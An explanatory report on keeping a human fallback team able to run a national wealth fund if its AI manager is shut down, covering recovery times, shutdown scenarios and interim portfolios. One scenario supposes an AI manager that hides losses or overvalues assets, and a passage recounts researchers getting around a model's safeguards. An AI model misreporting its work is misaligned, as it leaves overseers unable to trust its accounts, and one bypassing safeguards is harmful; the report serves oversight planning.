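# Keeping People Able to Run a National Fund if Its AI Manager Is Shut Down

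## What a national fund does and why replacing its AI manager requires people

A national fund, or sovereign wealth fund, is a pool of savings that a government owns and invests for its citizens. The money often comes from oil and gas, or from other revenue the state does not need to spend immediately. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026) describes such funds as typically government entities with professional investors on staff and a concrete investment goal. Specific laws set how money enters a fund and when it can be withdrawn. Invest in Spain (2026), the Spanish government's investment agency, counts 109 active funds with more than $15 trillion in assets. The largest is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, worth $2.4 trillion in August 2026 according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026).

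No country has yet put an AI system in charge of its fund. Suppose one did, and let this AI manager make and execute most investment decisions under rules that people set. The owner would presumably keep a replacement right, the legal power to remove the AI manager and appoint another manager. A shutdown would follow if the owner used that right, the system failed, or a supplier cut off access. The fund would still hold thousands of investments, and a group of people, the fallback team, would have to run it with ordinary software. How hard that would be depends on what a fund's manager does.

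### Who owns the fund and what its manager does

The Norwegian people own Norway's fund, and parliament and government act for them. The Ministry of Finance is formally responsible for the fund and delegates the daily work to the central bank, Norges Bank, whose investment arm is Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM's *Strategy 28*, the plan for 2026 to 2028, describes this division of labour. Under the ministry's *Government Pension Fund Global Management Mandate* (2015), the ministry deposits kroner with the bank, which invests them in its own name. An AI manager in this arrangement would own nothing. Shutting it down would not change who holds title to the shares, but it would remove the manager that had been deciding what to do with them.

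A mandate is a document that sets out the owner's goals and limits for the manager. Under Norway's mandate, the manager must seek the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk. Parliament endorses the choices that matter most for risk and return, while people close to the markets make the operational decisions. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) defends this arrangement as necessary. An AI manager would take over the operational decisions.

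The central measure in the mandate is the benchmark, a published index of shares and bonds against which the owner measures the fund's return. Norway's is 70 per cent shares and 30 per cent bonds. Professionals measure the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point. Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, told parliament in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) that the fund returned 28 basis points less than its benchmark in 2025. The fund held more than 21,000 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK) at the end of that year, so even one basis point is worth about NOK 2.1 billion.

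The mandate also limits tracking error, which is how far the fund's return is expected to stray from the benchmark's in a year. The limit is 1.25 percentage points, up from 1 point before 2016, according to the pensions magazine IPE. A fund at that limit should land within 1.25 points of its benchmark in roughly two years out of three.

Much of the daily work follows from these few rules. The manager has to invest new money from the state, dividends and the proceeds of maturing bonds. It also has to rebalance when market movements change the mix of shares and bonds. If shares rose by a fifth while bond prices stayed the same, a fund of NOK 21,000 billion that began at 70/30 would end up with almost 74 per cent in shares, and getting back to 70 would mean selling about NOK 880 billion of them. NBIM rebalances only once the drift passes limits set in advance, but the orders can then be very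 large, and selling that much clumsily pushes down the prices the fund gets.

Orders then have to become completed trades. Large funds keep their securities with a custodian bank, which settles the trades by exchanging shares for cash. Norges Bank Investment Management handles 49 million transactions a year and has automated 98 per cent of them. The other 2 per cent comes to nearly a million a year, or close to 4,000 every working day.

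The manager also votes at shareholder meetings. NBIM invests in about 7,000 companies, which choose their own meeting dates, and a vote not cast in time is lost. The manager must value everything the fund holds as well. Listed shares have a quoted price, but somebody has to estimate the value of assets that don't trade on an exchange, such as the fund's 25 per cent of Regent Street in London or a stake in an offshore wind project.

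Finally, the manager pays money out, which is much more urgent for some funds than for others. NBIM describes its capital as stable and patient, and it rarely has to sell. Schena notes that Alaska's Permanent Fund, which holds $91 billion, helps finance the state budget and has paid residents a dividend since 1982, set at $1,200 each for 2026. A late dividend payment would affect nearly every household in the state.

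### How far funds have handed decisions to AI

NBIM uses AI enthusiastically, but its people still make the investment decisions. At a seminar in March 2026, its head of machine learning, Stian Kirkeberg, said that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) would in time make limited decisions while "we just monitor what it does". The fund was moving that way but had not started because the tools still made errors, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*. Tangen said that other investment firms had automated their investment decisions, but that NBIM was under less pressure to do so because it invests for the long term. The one exception he gave was that the fund uses AI to analyse when to trade and when to wait.

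Two months later Tangen told parliament that all 680 employees use AI daily and that more than half write code. He put the productivity gain at over 20 per cent, based on staff self-reports in an internal survey. Trading costs fell by 30 per cent between 2023 and 2025, a saving of NOK 4.8 billion. AI contributed significantly to that saving, but so did other measures, and he did not give AI's share.

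*Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, June 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the tools. An agent system reads news, government filings and local media in many languages, screens all 7,000 companies for trouble such as supply-chain disruption, and passes what it finds to human analysts. A second tool drafts agendas for the roughly 3,200 meetings a year between portfolio managers and company executives. Preparing for each meeting has typically taken about three hours.

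People at Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) choose the investments, but machines already carry out nearly all of the transactions. In its plan for 2026 to 2028, NBIM intends to halve its manual processes, route more trading through automated algorithms and set up "digital colleagues" for routine tasks, while promising that technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it". *Attacking on all sides*, a report on the Arendalsuka political gathering of August 2025, recounts that NBIM's technology chief, Birgitte Bryne, spoke there of software that works "like an extra employee that is digital". A fund can keep the promise about judgment and still lose the ability to operate by hand, which may well be a more immediate problem for a fallback team than a loss of judgment.

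Kazakhstan has formally gone further. In October 2025 its state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented SKAI, an AI system built on a Kazakh language model, as an independent board member with voting rights. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes a system that draws on the board's decisions since 2008 and runs on a supercomputer inside the country. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial decisions. The fund's account of the first meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), describes SKAI presenting figures on purchases from domestic producers and an estimate for the rest of the year, but does not mention it voting.

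Even if SKAI did cast a vote, it would be one of several on a board that the prime minister chairs. Unlike Norway's fund, Samruk-Kazyna is a holding company that controls the national railway, the power grid operator and large oil, gas and uranium firms, with assets that the president put at $96 billion. A seat on its board is very different from authority to trade a portfolio, which no national fund is known to have given an AI system.

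The same fund has since had to replace its human chief executive abruptly. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that investigators detained Nurlan Zhakupov on 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and that a former mayor of Astana took over twenty days later, on 1 December. When a chief executive leaves, the accountants, traders and lawyers who work under them stay, but if an AI manager had taken over those jobs, shutting it down would remove most of the organisation as well.

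### Why the right to replace needs a capable successor

A replacement right is supposed to correct and to deter. It corrects when the owner removes an AI manager that is losing money, breaking its mandate or behaving in ways nobody can explain. It deters because a supplier that can lose the contract has a reason to fix faults and keep its fees reasonable. (Whether the prospect of removal would also influence the AI system itself is a separate and far less certain matter.)

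Both effects depend on what a shutdown would cost. The owner gains by shutting down the AI manager only when the expected harm from leaving it in place is greater than the cost of the shutdown. If a badly prepared shutdown cost Norway's fund 50 basis points, a number chosen purely for illustration, the loss would be about NOK 105 billion, and a sensible owner would tolerate any misconduct expected to do less damage than that. The supplier can also work out how much misconduct the owner would tolerate. A fallback team lowers the cost of a shutdown, so it widens the range of faults worth acting on, even in years when no shutdown takes place.

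Funds already apply this logic to human firms. Norges Bank Investment Management hires external managers for markets where it cannot easily build the expertise itself, and it makes a point of discontinuing what does not work. It can be strict because it has several hundred investment professionals of its own who can take back the shares or find another firm. The right to dismiss a manager is easier to use when a fund has many managers than when it has only one.

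The owner could perhaps freeze the portfolio and wait for a day or two, since the custodian would still have the securities. In a longer freeze, cash would pile up, shareholder votes and payment dates would pass, and the portfolio would drift away from its benchmark. Even following an index takes work because its contents change, and NBIM avoids copying its benchmark mechanically because doing so costs more.

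The fund could do without active management for a while. Norway's fund would be NOK 400 to 600 billion smaller had NBIM not managed it actively, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. That is 2 or 3 per cent of the fund's value, and it took decades to build up. This suggests that a few months of simply holding an index would be tolerable, provided someone competent was in charge. The comparison is limited because NBIM stays close to its benchmark, while an AI manager with a looser mandate might leave behind a portfolio that no human team had ever run.

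An outside firm or a second AI system could take over permanently, but people still have to give the custodian valid instructions on the first morning and judge whether the next manager is competent. A second AI system may also have the same fault that led to the first one's shutdown, or come from the same supplier, in which case the shutdown stops both.

A fund gradually loses the ability to take over from its AI manager while the AI does well. Unused skills decay, though evidence on how fast has to come from other fields. Funds also stop hiring for work that software does. Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* (2025) reports an early case at NBIM. Reuters reported that Tangen expects total headcount to stay at around 700 but roles to move from back-end administration towards investment. That is a sensible use of staff today, but a fallback team would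 rely heavily on people who know the back end. The meeting tool also erodes staff knowledge. Preparing for 3,200 meetings a year at three hours each comes to 9,600 hours, and portfolio managers got to know the companies during some of that time.

None of this damage would appear in the fund's results. Returns under a good AI manager would look fine and the staff would seem to have too little to do, so the case for cutting them would seem a little stronger each year.

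The most serious objection to keeping a reserve team is that the money may be wasted. The fund's mandate is to earn the highest return after costs, and a reserve team adds salaries for people waiting for a shutdown that may never come. Good professionals do not enjoy rehearsing a job that a machine does better, so the best would leave, and the public might end up paying for a team that could not do the work when needed. An owner worried about failure could instead spend the money on a more reliable AI manager, or on a contract with an outside firm that promises to step in.

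A rough test is to compare the reserve's yearly cost with the yearly chance of a shutdown multiplied by the loss the team would prevent. If a prepared team would save 1 per cent of the fund in a shutdown, and the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent a year, the reserve is worth up to one basis point of the fund a year, before counting its effect on the supplier's conduct. For Norway one basis point is NOK 2.1 billion, more than enough for a sizeable team. For Alaska it is about $9 million, which would pay for far fewer people, although many of the tasks are the same. A small fund could therefore reasonably reach the opposite answer from a large one.

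Both of those 1 per cent figures are placeholders. Whether the doubt is justified depends on how likely a shutdown is, how much damage an unprepared one would do, how many people it takes to prevent that damage, and how long they stay capable without regular practice. Pension funds, airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have had to answer versions of the last three questions and spend money accordingly. The likelihood of a shutdown is harder to estimate because nobody has a record of AI managers to base it on.

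## What must keep running after a shutdown, and how soon

An unprepared shutdown would hurt some parts of a fund within hours and others hardly at all. A missed payment on a derivatives contract can cause serious losses by the next day, while a two-month delay in buying an office building may cost nothing. Before deciding how many people to keep in reserve, the owner needs a list of the fund's functions and an estimate of the harm each day of interruption would do. The owner can then set a recovery time for each function, which is the longest it can be interrupted before the harm becomes unacceptable.

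### How to set recovery times

Continuity planners call this exercise a business impact analysis. The international standard ISO 22301, *Security and resilience* (2019), defines it as the "process of analysing the impact over time of a disruption on the organization". The analysis produces a list of requirements with a reason for each. ISO wrote the standard for organisations of every type and size, so a fund has to work out its own recovery times.

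A companion guide, ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), sets out the order of work. Planners start with the services the organisation delivers, identify the most urgent activities behind them, and set a target time for restoring each one. They then identify the people, systems and suppliers needed to meet the targets, get management's approval, and review the analysis every year or after a significant change. Starting with services matters because a fund that started with its software would probably plan to restart the AI manager, which a shutdown rules out.

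The target time for restoring a service should be shorter than the limit on how long it can be down, to leave room for things to go wrong. PECB, a certification body, gives the example of a bank that aims to restore online payments within 6 hours. BSI (2024), Britain's standards organisation, calls the limit the maximum acceptable outage, the point at which the effects become unacceptable. The consultancy WTW (2025) describes a hypothetical asset manager that expects to restore its client app within 8 hours and has set its limit at two days.

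A fund also has to decide how good the restored service must be and how much data it can lose. BSI uses the term minimum business continuity objective for the lowest level of service an organisation will accept during a disruption. For a national fund, that might mean keeping the share of equities within 3 percentage points of its target, with no attempt to beat the benchmark. PECB gives the example of a hospital, where patient monitoring can lose no data but the billing system can lose a day's worth because staff can re-enter the figures. A fund could lose a week of research notes without much trouble, but a single missing trade would make its cash figures wrong.

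UK regulators have turned similar ideas into binding rules. *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, requires firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important business service. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* explains this as the first point at which a disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or risk to market integrity. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has similar expectations, which it describes as a proportionate minimum standard.

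These rules would not normally bind a foreign government's fund, but much of their detail is still useful. The FCA tells firms to consider each service separately, so "investment operations" would be too broad an entry. It also tells them to allow for peak demand. A fund that pays citizens once a year should therefore consider a shutdown in the week before the payment. Firms must be able to stay within their tolerances in a "severe but plausible" disruption. The scenarios they should consider include corrupted data, missing key people and the loss of a supplier, all of which an AI manager's shutdown could easily cause at once.

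The FCA says a firm should generally not rush a service back within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients or markets. The firm may resume a reduced service if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. For a fund, this means a fallback team with an unreliable list of holdings should miss a rebalancing deadline rather than trade from the list.

WTW points out that time is an incomplete measure of harm. In its example, a hypothetical asset manager estimates that a week without its app would cost £30 million. A fund should likewise put an estimated cost beside each recovery time, because the daily cost of an outage varies enormously between functions.

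### Recovery times for a hypothetical fund

Suppose a fund holds $100 billion, mostly in foreign shares and bonds, and receives $10 billion a year in oil revenue. It has also hedged $20 billion of its foreign assets with contracts that fix an exchange rate in advance, so that it loses less in its home currency if foreign currencies fall.

If those foreign currencies rise by 2 per cent, the hedges lose about $400 million. The banks on the other side of the contracts then make a margin call, a demand for cash or securities to cover the loss, often due by the next business day. The fund's foreign assets gain about as much as the hedges lose, but that gain is not cash. Failing to pay is a default, which may allow the banks to cancel all the contracts, so missing one day's payment could leave the whole $20 billion unprotected.

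Leaving cash uninvested does far less damage. Oil revenue, dividends and interest might bring in $13 billion a year, or $50 million per working day. In a month without new investment, roughly $1 billion would build up. If shares and bonds earn 4 percentage points a year more than cash, the delay would cost about $1.75 million, less than a fifth of a basis point of the fund.

No regulator or standard cited above gives recovery times for a national fund, so all the times in this table are the author's own estimates. An owner should replace them with figures from its contracts and payment calendar.

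| Function | What happens if it stops | Estimated recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Watching orders still open at brokers | Brokers keep filling the AI manager's orders with nobody supervising | 1 hour |
| Margin calls on derivatives | The fund defaults and may lose its contracts | Same day |
| Settling trades already agreed | Trades fail, penalties build up and brokers may stop dealing with the fund | Same day |
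| Payments to citizens or the treasury | Households or public services go without money they were counting on | 1 day after the due date |
| Renewing currency hedges | About $1.5 billion of three-month contracts expire each week, leaving assets exposed | 2 business days |
| Corporate actions, such as takeover offers and sales of new shares | Deadlines pass and valuable rights can lapse | 2 business days |
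| Paying instalments promised to private funds | The fund may forfeit part of its stake | 5 business days |
| Rebalancing | The mix of shares and bonds drifts from the mandate | 2 to 4 weeks, or a few days in a crash |
| Share voting | Votes are lost, usually at little financial cost | 4 weeks, or 1 week in the main meeting season |
| New investment | Cash builds up and earns less | 1 to 2 months |
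| Buying, selling and valuing private assets | Deals fall through and valuations go out of date | 3 months, or the next reporting date if sooner |

Open orders are easy to overlook. An AI manager might spread a large sale over several days and leave instructions with a dozen brokers. Those instructions would stay in effect after the shutdown, so someone has to cancel them or take responsibility for them before doing anything else.

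A fund can lose millions of dollars by failing to respond to a corporate action. Say the fund owns $200 million of a company whose shares trade at $100, and the company offers its shareholders one new share at $70 for every four they hold. After the sale, each share should be worth about $94. A shareholder who buys the new shares, or sells the right to buy them, is compensated for the fall. A fund that does nothing could lose up to $12 million, although in some markets the company sells unused rights and passes the proceeds to the shareholders who held them.

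Some work also has to start well before its deadline. To pay the treasury $500 million on the first of the month, the fund may have to sell foreign shares, wait a day or two for the trades to settle, convert the currency and transfer the money. The payment can be a day late at most, so the fund has to start selling about a week before it is due. Nearly every task depends on an accurate list of holdings, cash and unsettled trades, so the team needs that list within an hour or two of the shutdown.

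The owner can make arrangements in advance that give people more time to respond to a shutdown. It could keep $1 billion in cash at the custodian, enough to cover a 5 per cent currency move against the hedges in the example, and authorise the bank to pay verified margin calls from it. Standing instructions could cover routine votes and common corporate actions. These arrangements cost little, might extend a deadline from hours to days, and would reduce the number of people who have to be available at night.

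The work due in the first two days requires back-office staff who have the authority to approve payments, know the custodian's deadlines and can tell a genuine margin call from a mistaken one. Hardly any of this work requires an opinion about markets.

### The kinds of shutdown to plan for

The same recovery times are much harder to meet in some shutdowns than in others, because the team may have months to prepare or no time at all, and the AI manager's records may be complete, unavailable or wrong. The entries below are judgments about what an owner could reasonably expect.

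| Shutdown | Notice | Help from the AI manager | Records the team can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled replacement | Months | Yes, it can work alongside its successor | The fund's own records, checked against the custodian's |
| Sudden stop by the owner | Minutes or hours for the team | Possible, but the owner may not want it | The custodian's and brokers' records, with the AI manager's as a cross-check |
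| Withdrawal by a supplier or foreign government | Hours at most | No | Whatever the fund stores outside the supplier's systems |
| Stop during a market crash | Probably none | Depends on why it stopped | The custodian's list of holdings, though prices may be unreliable |
| Discovery that past decisions cannot be trusted | None, and the damage may go back months | No | Only records from the custodian, brokers and other outside parties |

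A scheduled replacement barely counts as a disruption, which ISO defines as something that causes an unplanned departure from normal service. The owner can choose a week with few payments, and the outgoing AI manager can finish its trades and explain unusual holdings. A fund that rehearses only scheduled replacements learns little about handling other kinds of shutdown.

An owner that stops the AI manager suddenly usually does so because leaving it running for a notice period looks too dangerous. Governments do issue such orders. In February 2026, President Trump told all US federal agencies to stop using the models of Anthropic, an American AI company, after a dispute over contract terms (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An owner acting on its own decision can at least choose the time. If it stops the system late on a Friday, after the markets close, the fallback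 team has the weekend to get organized.

A market crash shortens the time people have to restore several functions. If shares fell by 25 per cent and bonds held steady, a $100 billion fund with 70 per cent in shares would drop to under 64 per cent, and returning to 70 would mean buying about $5 billion of shares in a falling market. Margin calls would also be larger and more frequent. A crash may well coincide with the shutdown, since heavy losses are an obvious reason for an owner to stop an AI manager. The mandate could allow a new team to postpone rebalancing for a few weeks, which might reduce returns but would spare people from making their largest trades just as they take over.

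The hardest case is probably one where the AI manager's past decisions cannot be trusted. Suppose an audit finds that it has been overvaluing private assets or hiding losses. The custodian can still confirm what the fund owns, but the AI's valuations, risk estimates and stated reasons for holding assets are all in doubt. The banks will still expect their margin payments, so the team cannot stop until it has checked everything. It would have to pay the obligations that an outside party can confirm and hold back on discretionary trades, in line with the FCA's exception for services that are unsafe to restore quickly.

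A plan that assumes no notice, no help and only outside records would cover nearly all of these shutdowns, but it would also cost the most. Nobody knows how often each kind of shutdown would occur, though withdrawal by a foreign government happened in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both versions, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

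The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, which would have cut off an American fund as well as a Norwegian one.

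Willison (2026), a software blogger, recorded when the shutdown took effect by running a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model stopped responding at 9:59 pm (almost 4 am on Saturday in Oslo), a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Willison had posted Anthropic's announcement by 9:01 pm, so a customer following the news had at least 58 minutes' notice.

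Anthropic may have had more warning. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying that officials had asked the company's chief executive earlier that week to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that he had declined. A supplier that expects to win a dispute with its government has little reason to alarm its customers, so a fund should not count on early warning.

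Customers protested, and some had to abandon work. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government that Sunday asking it to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A former US cyber official told the same outlet that the halt would cut short companies' security experiments with Mythos. In Britain, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Another MP, Tom Tugendhat, spoke of dozens of hospitals and companies. Neither report names a hospital or describes a service that failed.

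*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at the time by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggested that companies find every tool that called the models, directly or through another product, and disable or reroute it. It also suggested that they check their own policies, client commitments and testing procedures before switching to another model, and record when access stopped and what replaced it. A fund could do most of this before a shutdown. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, added that most contracts with AI providers allow suspension for regulatory reasons, so a customer may have little claim to compensation.

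Few businesses had prepared for the United States to cut off access. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said "almost nobody took seriously" that possibility and that no alternative was ready (Birchall, 2026, *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*).

Yet most customers had a fallback, because Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. The error message Willison received included instructions to switch to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so many customers could presumably return to what they had used the week before. That probably helps explain why Geir Arne Olsen, who heads the consultancy Netcompany in Norway, wrote in Digi.no's *Tre krav kan gi Norge større kontroll over KI* (2026) that the consequences had been limited this time. Olsen warned that they could be far more serious next time. A fund that had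 run its AI manager on the same model for two years would have found the switch much harder, and an order covering all of a supplier's models, like the one to US agencies in February, would have left no older version to use.

Access came back in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, although customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. According to The Decoder, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations at that point.

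Fable 5 also came back with a new safety filter. Anthropic's filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead. If an AI manager returned with a similar change, some of its work would pass to a different model without anyone at the fund deciding that it should. The fallback team would have to stay in charge while somebody tested the altered system.

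No investment fund appears to have publicly described how the withdrawal affected its work. The available accounts come from technology firms, politicians, lawyers and consultants, so we can only infer the effect on a fund from the dates.

If the hypothetical fund's AI manager had depended entirely on Fable 5, the timing would have been fortunate, because the order arrived after the New York stock market had closed for the weekend and the cutoff came 46 hours before Tokyo opened on Monday. The models were then unavailable for 12 weekdays. Without a fallback team, the fund would have exceeded its time limits for margin calls, settlement, hedges and corporate actions within the first week. It would also have missed votes in late June, when many Japanese companies hold annual meetings. New investment and private deals could have waited until Fable 5 returned.

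The next withdrawal may come at a worse time. If the June order had arrived at the same hour on a Tuesday, the cutoff would have come two hours into Tokyo's trading day, with the AI manager's orders still open. The next withdrawal may also affect more than one supplier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

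## Choosing an interim portfolio that people can run

The size of a fallback team depends mostly on what it has to run. Recovery times determine how soon the team must act. But the owner can decide years in advance how difficult the team's work will be by choosing an interim portfolio, the simpler set of holdings that the team runs until a permanent manager is in place.

Existing funds vary widely in how many people they employ relative to the money they manage. Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) oversaw $1.8 trillion with 187 employees, The Japan Times reports, while Norway's fund had 676 people for $1.92 trillion. Large retirement funds in Canada and California each employ more than 2,000 people to manage less than a third of GPIF's assets, though some of those people may administer pensions rather than invest. GPIF began by giving most of its money to outside firms to manage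 and holding mainly Japanese bonds. Its fees to managers and custodian banks are still very low, at 37.3 billion yen, or about 1.5 basis points of its assets, according to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024*.

Nevada's public pension fund, Nevada PERS, had about $74 billion in March 2026 (Nevada PERS, 2026). It holds its listed shares and bonds through index funds, which own whatever is in a published index, and Institutional Investor reports that it has made very few moves over the years in response to political or market events. Nevada PERS's *Popular Annual Financial Report* (2025) lists one chief investment officer and one deputy among its senior staff. Outside firms do the trading, so these two people don't run the whole portfolio alone, but a small team can look after a lot of money if it has few decisions to make.

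### Four ways to run the fund

A fallback team could freeze the holdings, move them toward the benchmark, keep active management in a few areas, or try to continue the AI manager's strategy. The entries below are the author's judgments.

| Choice | Skills people need | Trading required | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the holdings | Settlement, cash and collateral | Only what existing contracts force | The AI manager's positions go stale with nobody managing them |
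| Move toward the benchmark | The above, plus index management, share and bond trading, and currency | One large move, then new money, dividends and index changes | A costly move, and full exposure to any market fall |
| Keep active management in a few areas | The above, plus supervision of outside managers | Less to sell at the start | The team keeps areas it does not understand well enough |
| Continue the AI manager's strategy | Researchers, software engineers and a full trading desk | As much as the AI manager did | People hold large positions that they cannot explain |

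Freezing a large fund's portfolio still requires people, because the fund always has existing commitments. In practice, a freeze can only mean that the team takes no new positions while it meets those commitments. Norway's fund was worth NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025, according to NBIM's *Government Pension Fund Global Annual Report 2025*. NBIM's balance sheet for that date includes NOK 1,823 billion of shares and bonds on loan to other investors, and NOK 1,370 billion that the fund had borrowed against securities. The fund also owed NOK 141 billion for purchases that had not settled. It had NOK 19 billion in the bank and unsettled sales would bring in only NOK 39 billion, so somebody would have had to find the rest within days.

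The mix of shares and bonds in a frozen fund would drift fairly slowly. Shares returned 19.3 per cent in 2025 and bonds 5.4 per cent, so a fund that started the year at 70/30 and made no trades would have ended it with about 72.5 per cent in shares. Norway's mandate allows 60 to 80 per cent in shares. A frozen fund would still diverge from its benchmark in other ways. During the year, the number of companies in the Norwegian portfolio fell from 8,659 to 7,201, mainly because the index changed, and the fund received NOK 327 billion of new money.

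How long an owner can tolerate a freeze depends on the portfolio the AI manager left behind. Tracking error gives a rough estimate of how far that portfolio's return could drift from the benchmark's. The expected drift over six months is about 0.71 times the drift over a year (the square root of one half). NBIM's expected tracking error was 0.37 percentage points at the end of 2025, so in roughly two cases out of three a frozen portfolio would have ended six months within 0.26 points of the benchmark, or NOK 56 billion. At the mandate's limit of 1.25 points, the figure would be NOK 188 billion. For an AI manager with a very loose mandate and a tracking error of 5 points, it would be about NOK 750 billion. These estimates are probably too low, because an unattended position can become riskier than a managed one. A tighter limit on the AI manager's tracking error would therefore also reduce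 the risk that a fallback team could inherit.

Moving toward the benchmark removes most of that risk and doesn't require the team to judge individual companies. The team also doesn't have to buy every security in it. Norway's benchmark contained 7,397 companies and 19,193 bonds at the end of 2025, and NBIM followed it with 7,201 companies and only 7,600 bonds, since bonds with similar issuers and maturities tend to move together. How much the team must trade at first depends on how much the AI manager's portfolio differs from the benchmark. If 60 per cent of a $100 billion portfolio already matched, the team would have to sell $40 billion of holdings and buy $40 billion of others, at a cost that depends on how it carries out the handover.

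After that the work is steady but specialised. Besides routine buying and selling, Norges Bank lists handling cash, currency and securities lending. According to NBIM's *Investing in equities*, its team has been trading, indexing and lending the fund's holdings for about two decades. The team now relies on AI for part of the work, including models that predict index changes and help decide how to reinvest dividends, according to NBIM's *Strategy 25 close out report*. If those tools ran on the same system as the AI manager, the team would lose them too in a shutdown.

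A fallback team could trade less skilfully for a year without costing the fund much. Norges Bank estimates that its trading tools, only some of which use AI, cut trading costs by 15 to 20 per cent. In 2025 the fund spent NOK 6.7 billion on commissions and taxes for share trades, and lost an estimated NOK 14.5 billion more because prices moved while its traders were buying and selling. Without any of the tools, those costs would have been about NOK 4 to 5 billion higher, or about 2 basis points of the fund.

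Continuing the AI manager's strategy would preserve the most return in principle, but it is the option least suited to a small team. Even NBIM, which stays close to its benchmark, divides the work among 170 internal mandates. In 2025, 229 of its employees received performance-based pay, which is open only to those who work directly on investment decisions. People taking over a more ambitious strategy from an AI manager would need its data, a working version of its methods and a good understanding of why it held each position. They could copy its last portfolio, but the copy would go out of date, slowly for holdings such as a stake in a water company and within days for short-term positions such as a bet that two prices will converge by the end of the week.

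Continuing the AI manager's strategy also makes little sense if the owner shut the manager down because it no longer trusted the manager's decisions. Continuing makes more sense when the supplier expects to restore service within days, or when the strategy consists of written rules that people can apply in a spreadsheet. An owner could require the AI manager to keep a file with the reason for each large position and the conditions for selling it. People at the fund would have to check those reasons regularly, because an untested explanation may be wrong.

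### What holding the benchmark costs

NBIM's results show what the simplest workable interim portfolio would cost. NBIM groups its investing into three strategies. Market exposure means holding the broad index cheaply and lending out securities for a fee. Security selection means holding more or less of particular companies than the index does. Fund allocation means changing the overall mix of investments, including deciding to own property.

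From 2013 to 2025 the fund beat its benchmark by 0.19 percentage points a year. Market exposure added 0.18 points and security selection added 0.14, while fund allocation, mainly property, subtracted 0.12 (the parts are rounded). On NOK 21,268 billion, 0.19 points is about NOK 40 billion a year, so holding the benchmark for six months would have cost around NOK 20 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the fund. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reported that the fund had grown to NOK 22,014 billion by the end of September 2026, which would raise that cost only slightly.

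In some periods, holding the benchmark would have earned more. In 2025 Norway's fund trailed its benchmark for the third year in a row, and that year's shortfall cost it NOK 50 billion. The fund fell another 0.18 points behind in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). Over the past decade, NBIM's average gain over the benchmark was 0.42 times the yearly variation in that gain. For half a year the ratio drops to about 0.30. If the results followed a normal distribution, the benchmark would beat the fund in about 38 per cent of half-years. An owner who shut down a manager as good as NBIM and held the index for six months could therefore easily earn more than by keeping the manager.

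The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund* (2026) repeats an estimate that Norway's fund would be NOK 400 to 600 billion smaller without active management. That difference built up over 27 years, from 1998 to 2024. The estimate comes from *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)*, which the ministry commissioned from two economists at the Norwegian School of Economics (Døskeland and Sjuve, 2025). They multiplied each month's gain over the benchmark by the size of the fund, then let the accumulated gains grow at the benchmark's return. The result was NOK 611 billion before management costs and 402 billion after them. More than half of the larger sum built up in the last four years, when the fund was biggest. A percentage is therefore a better guide than a total to what a shutdown would cost.

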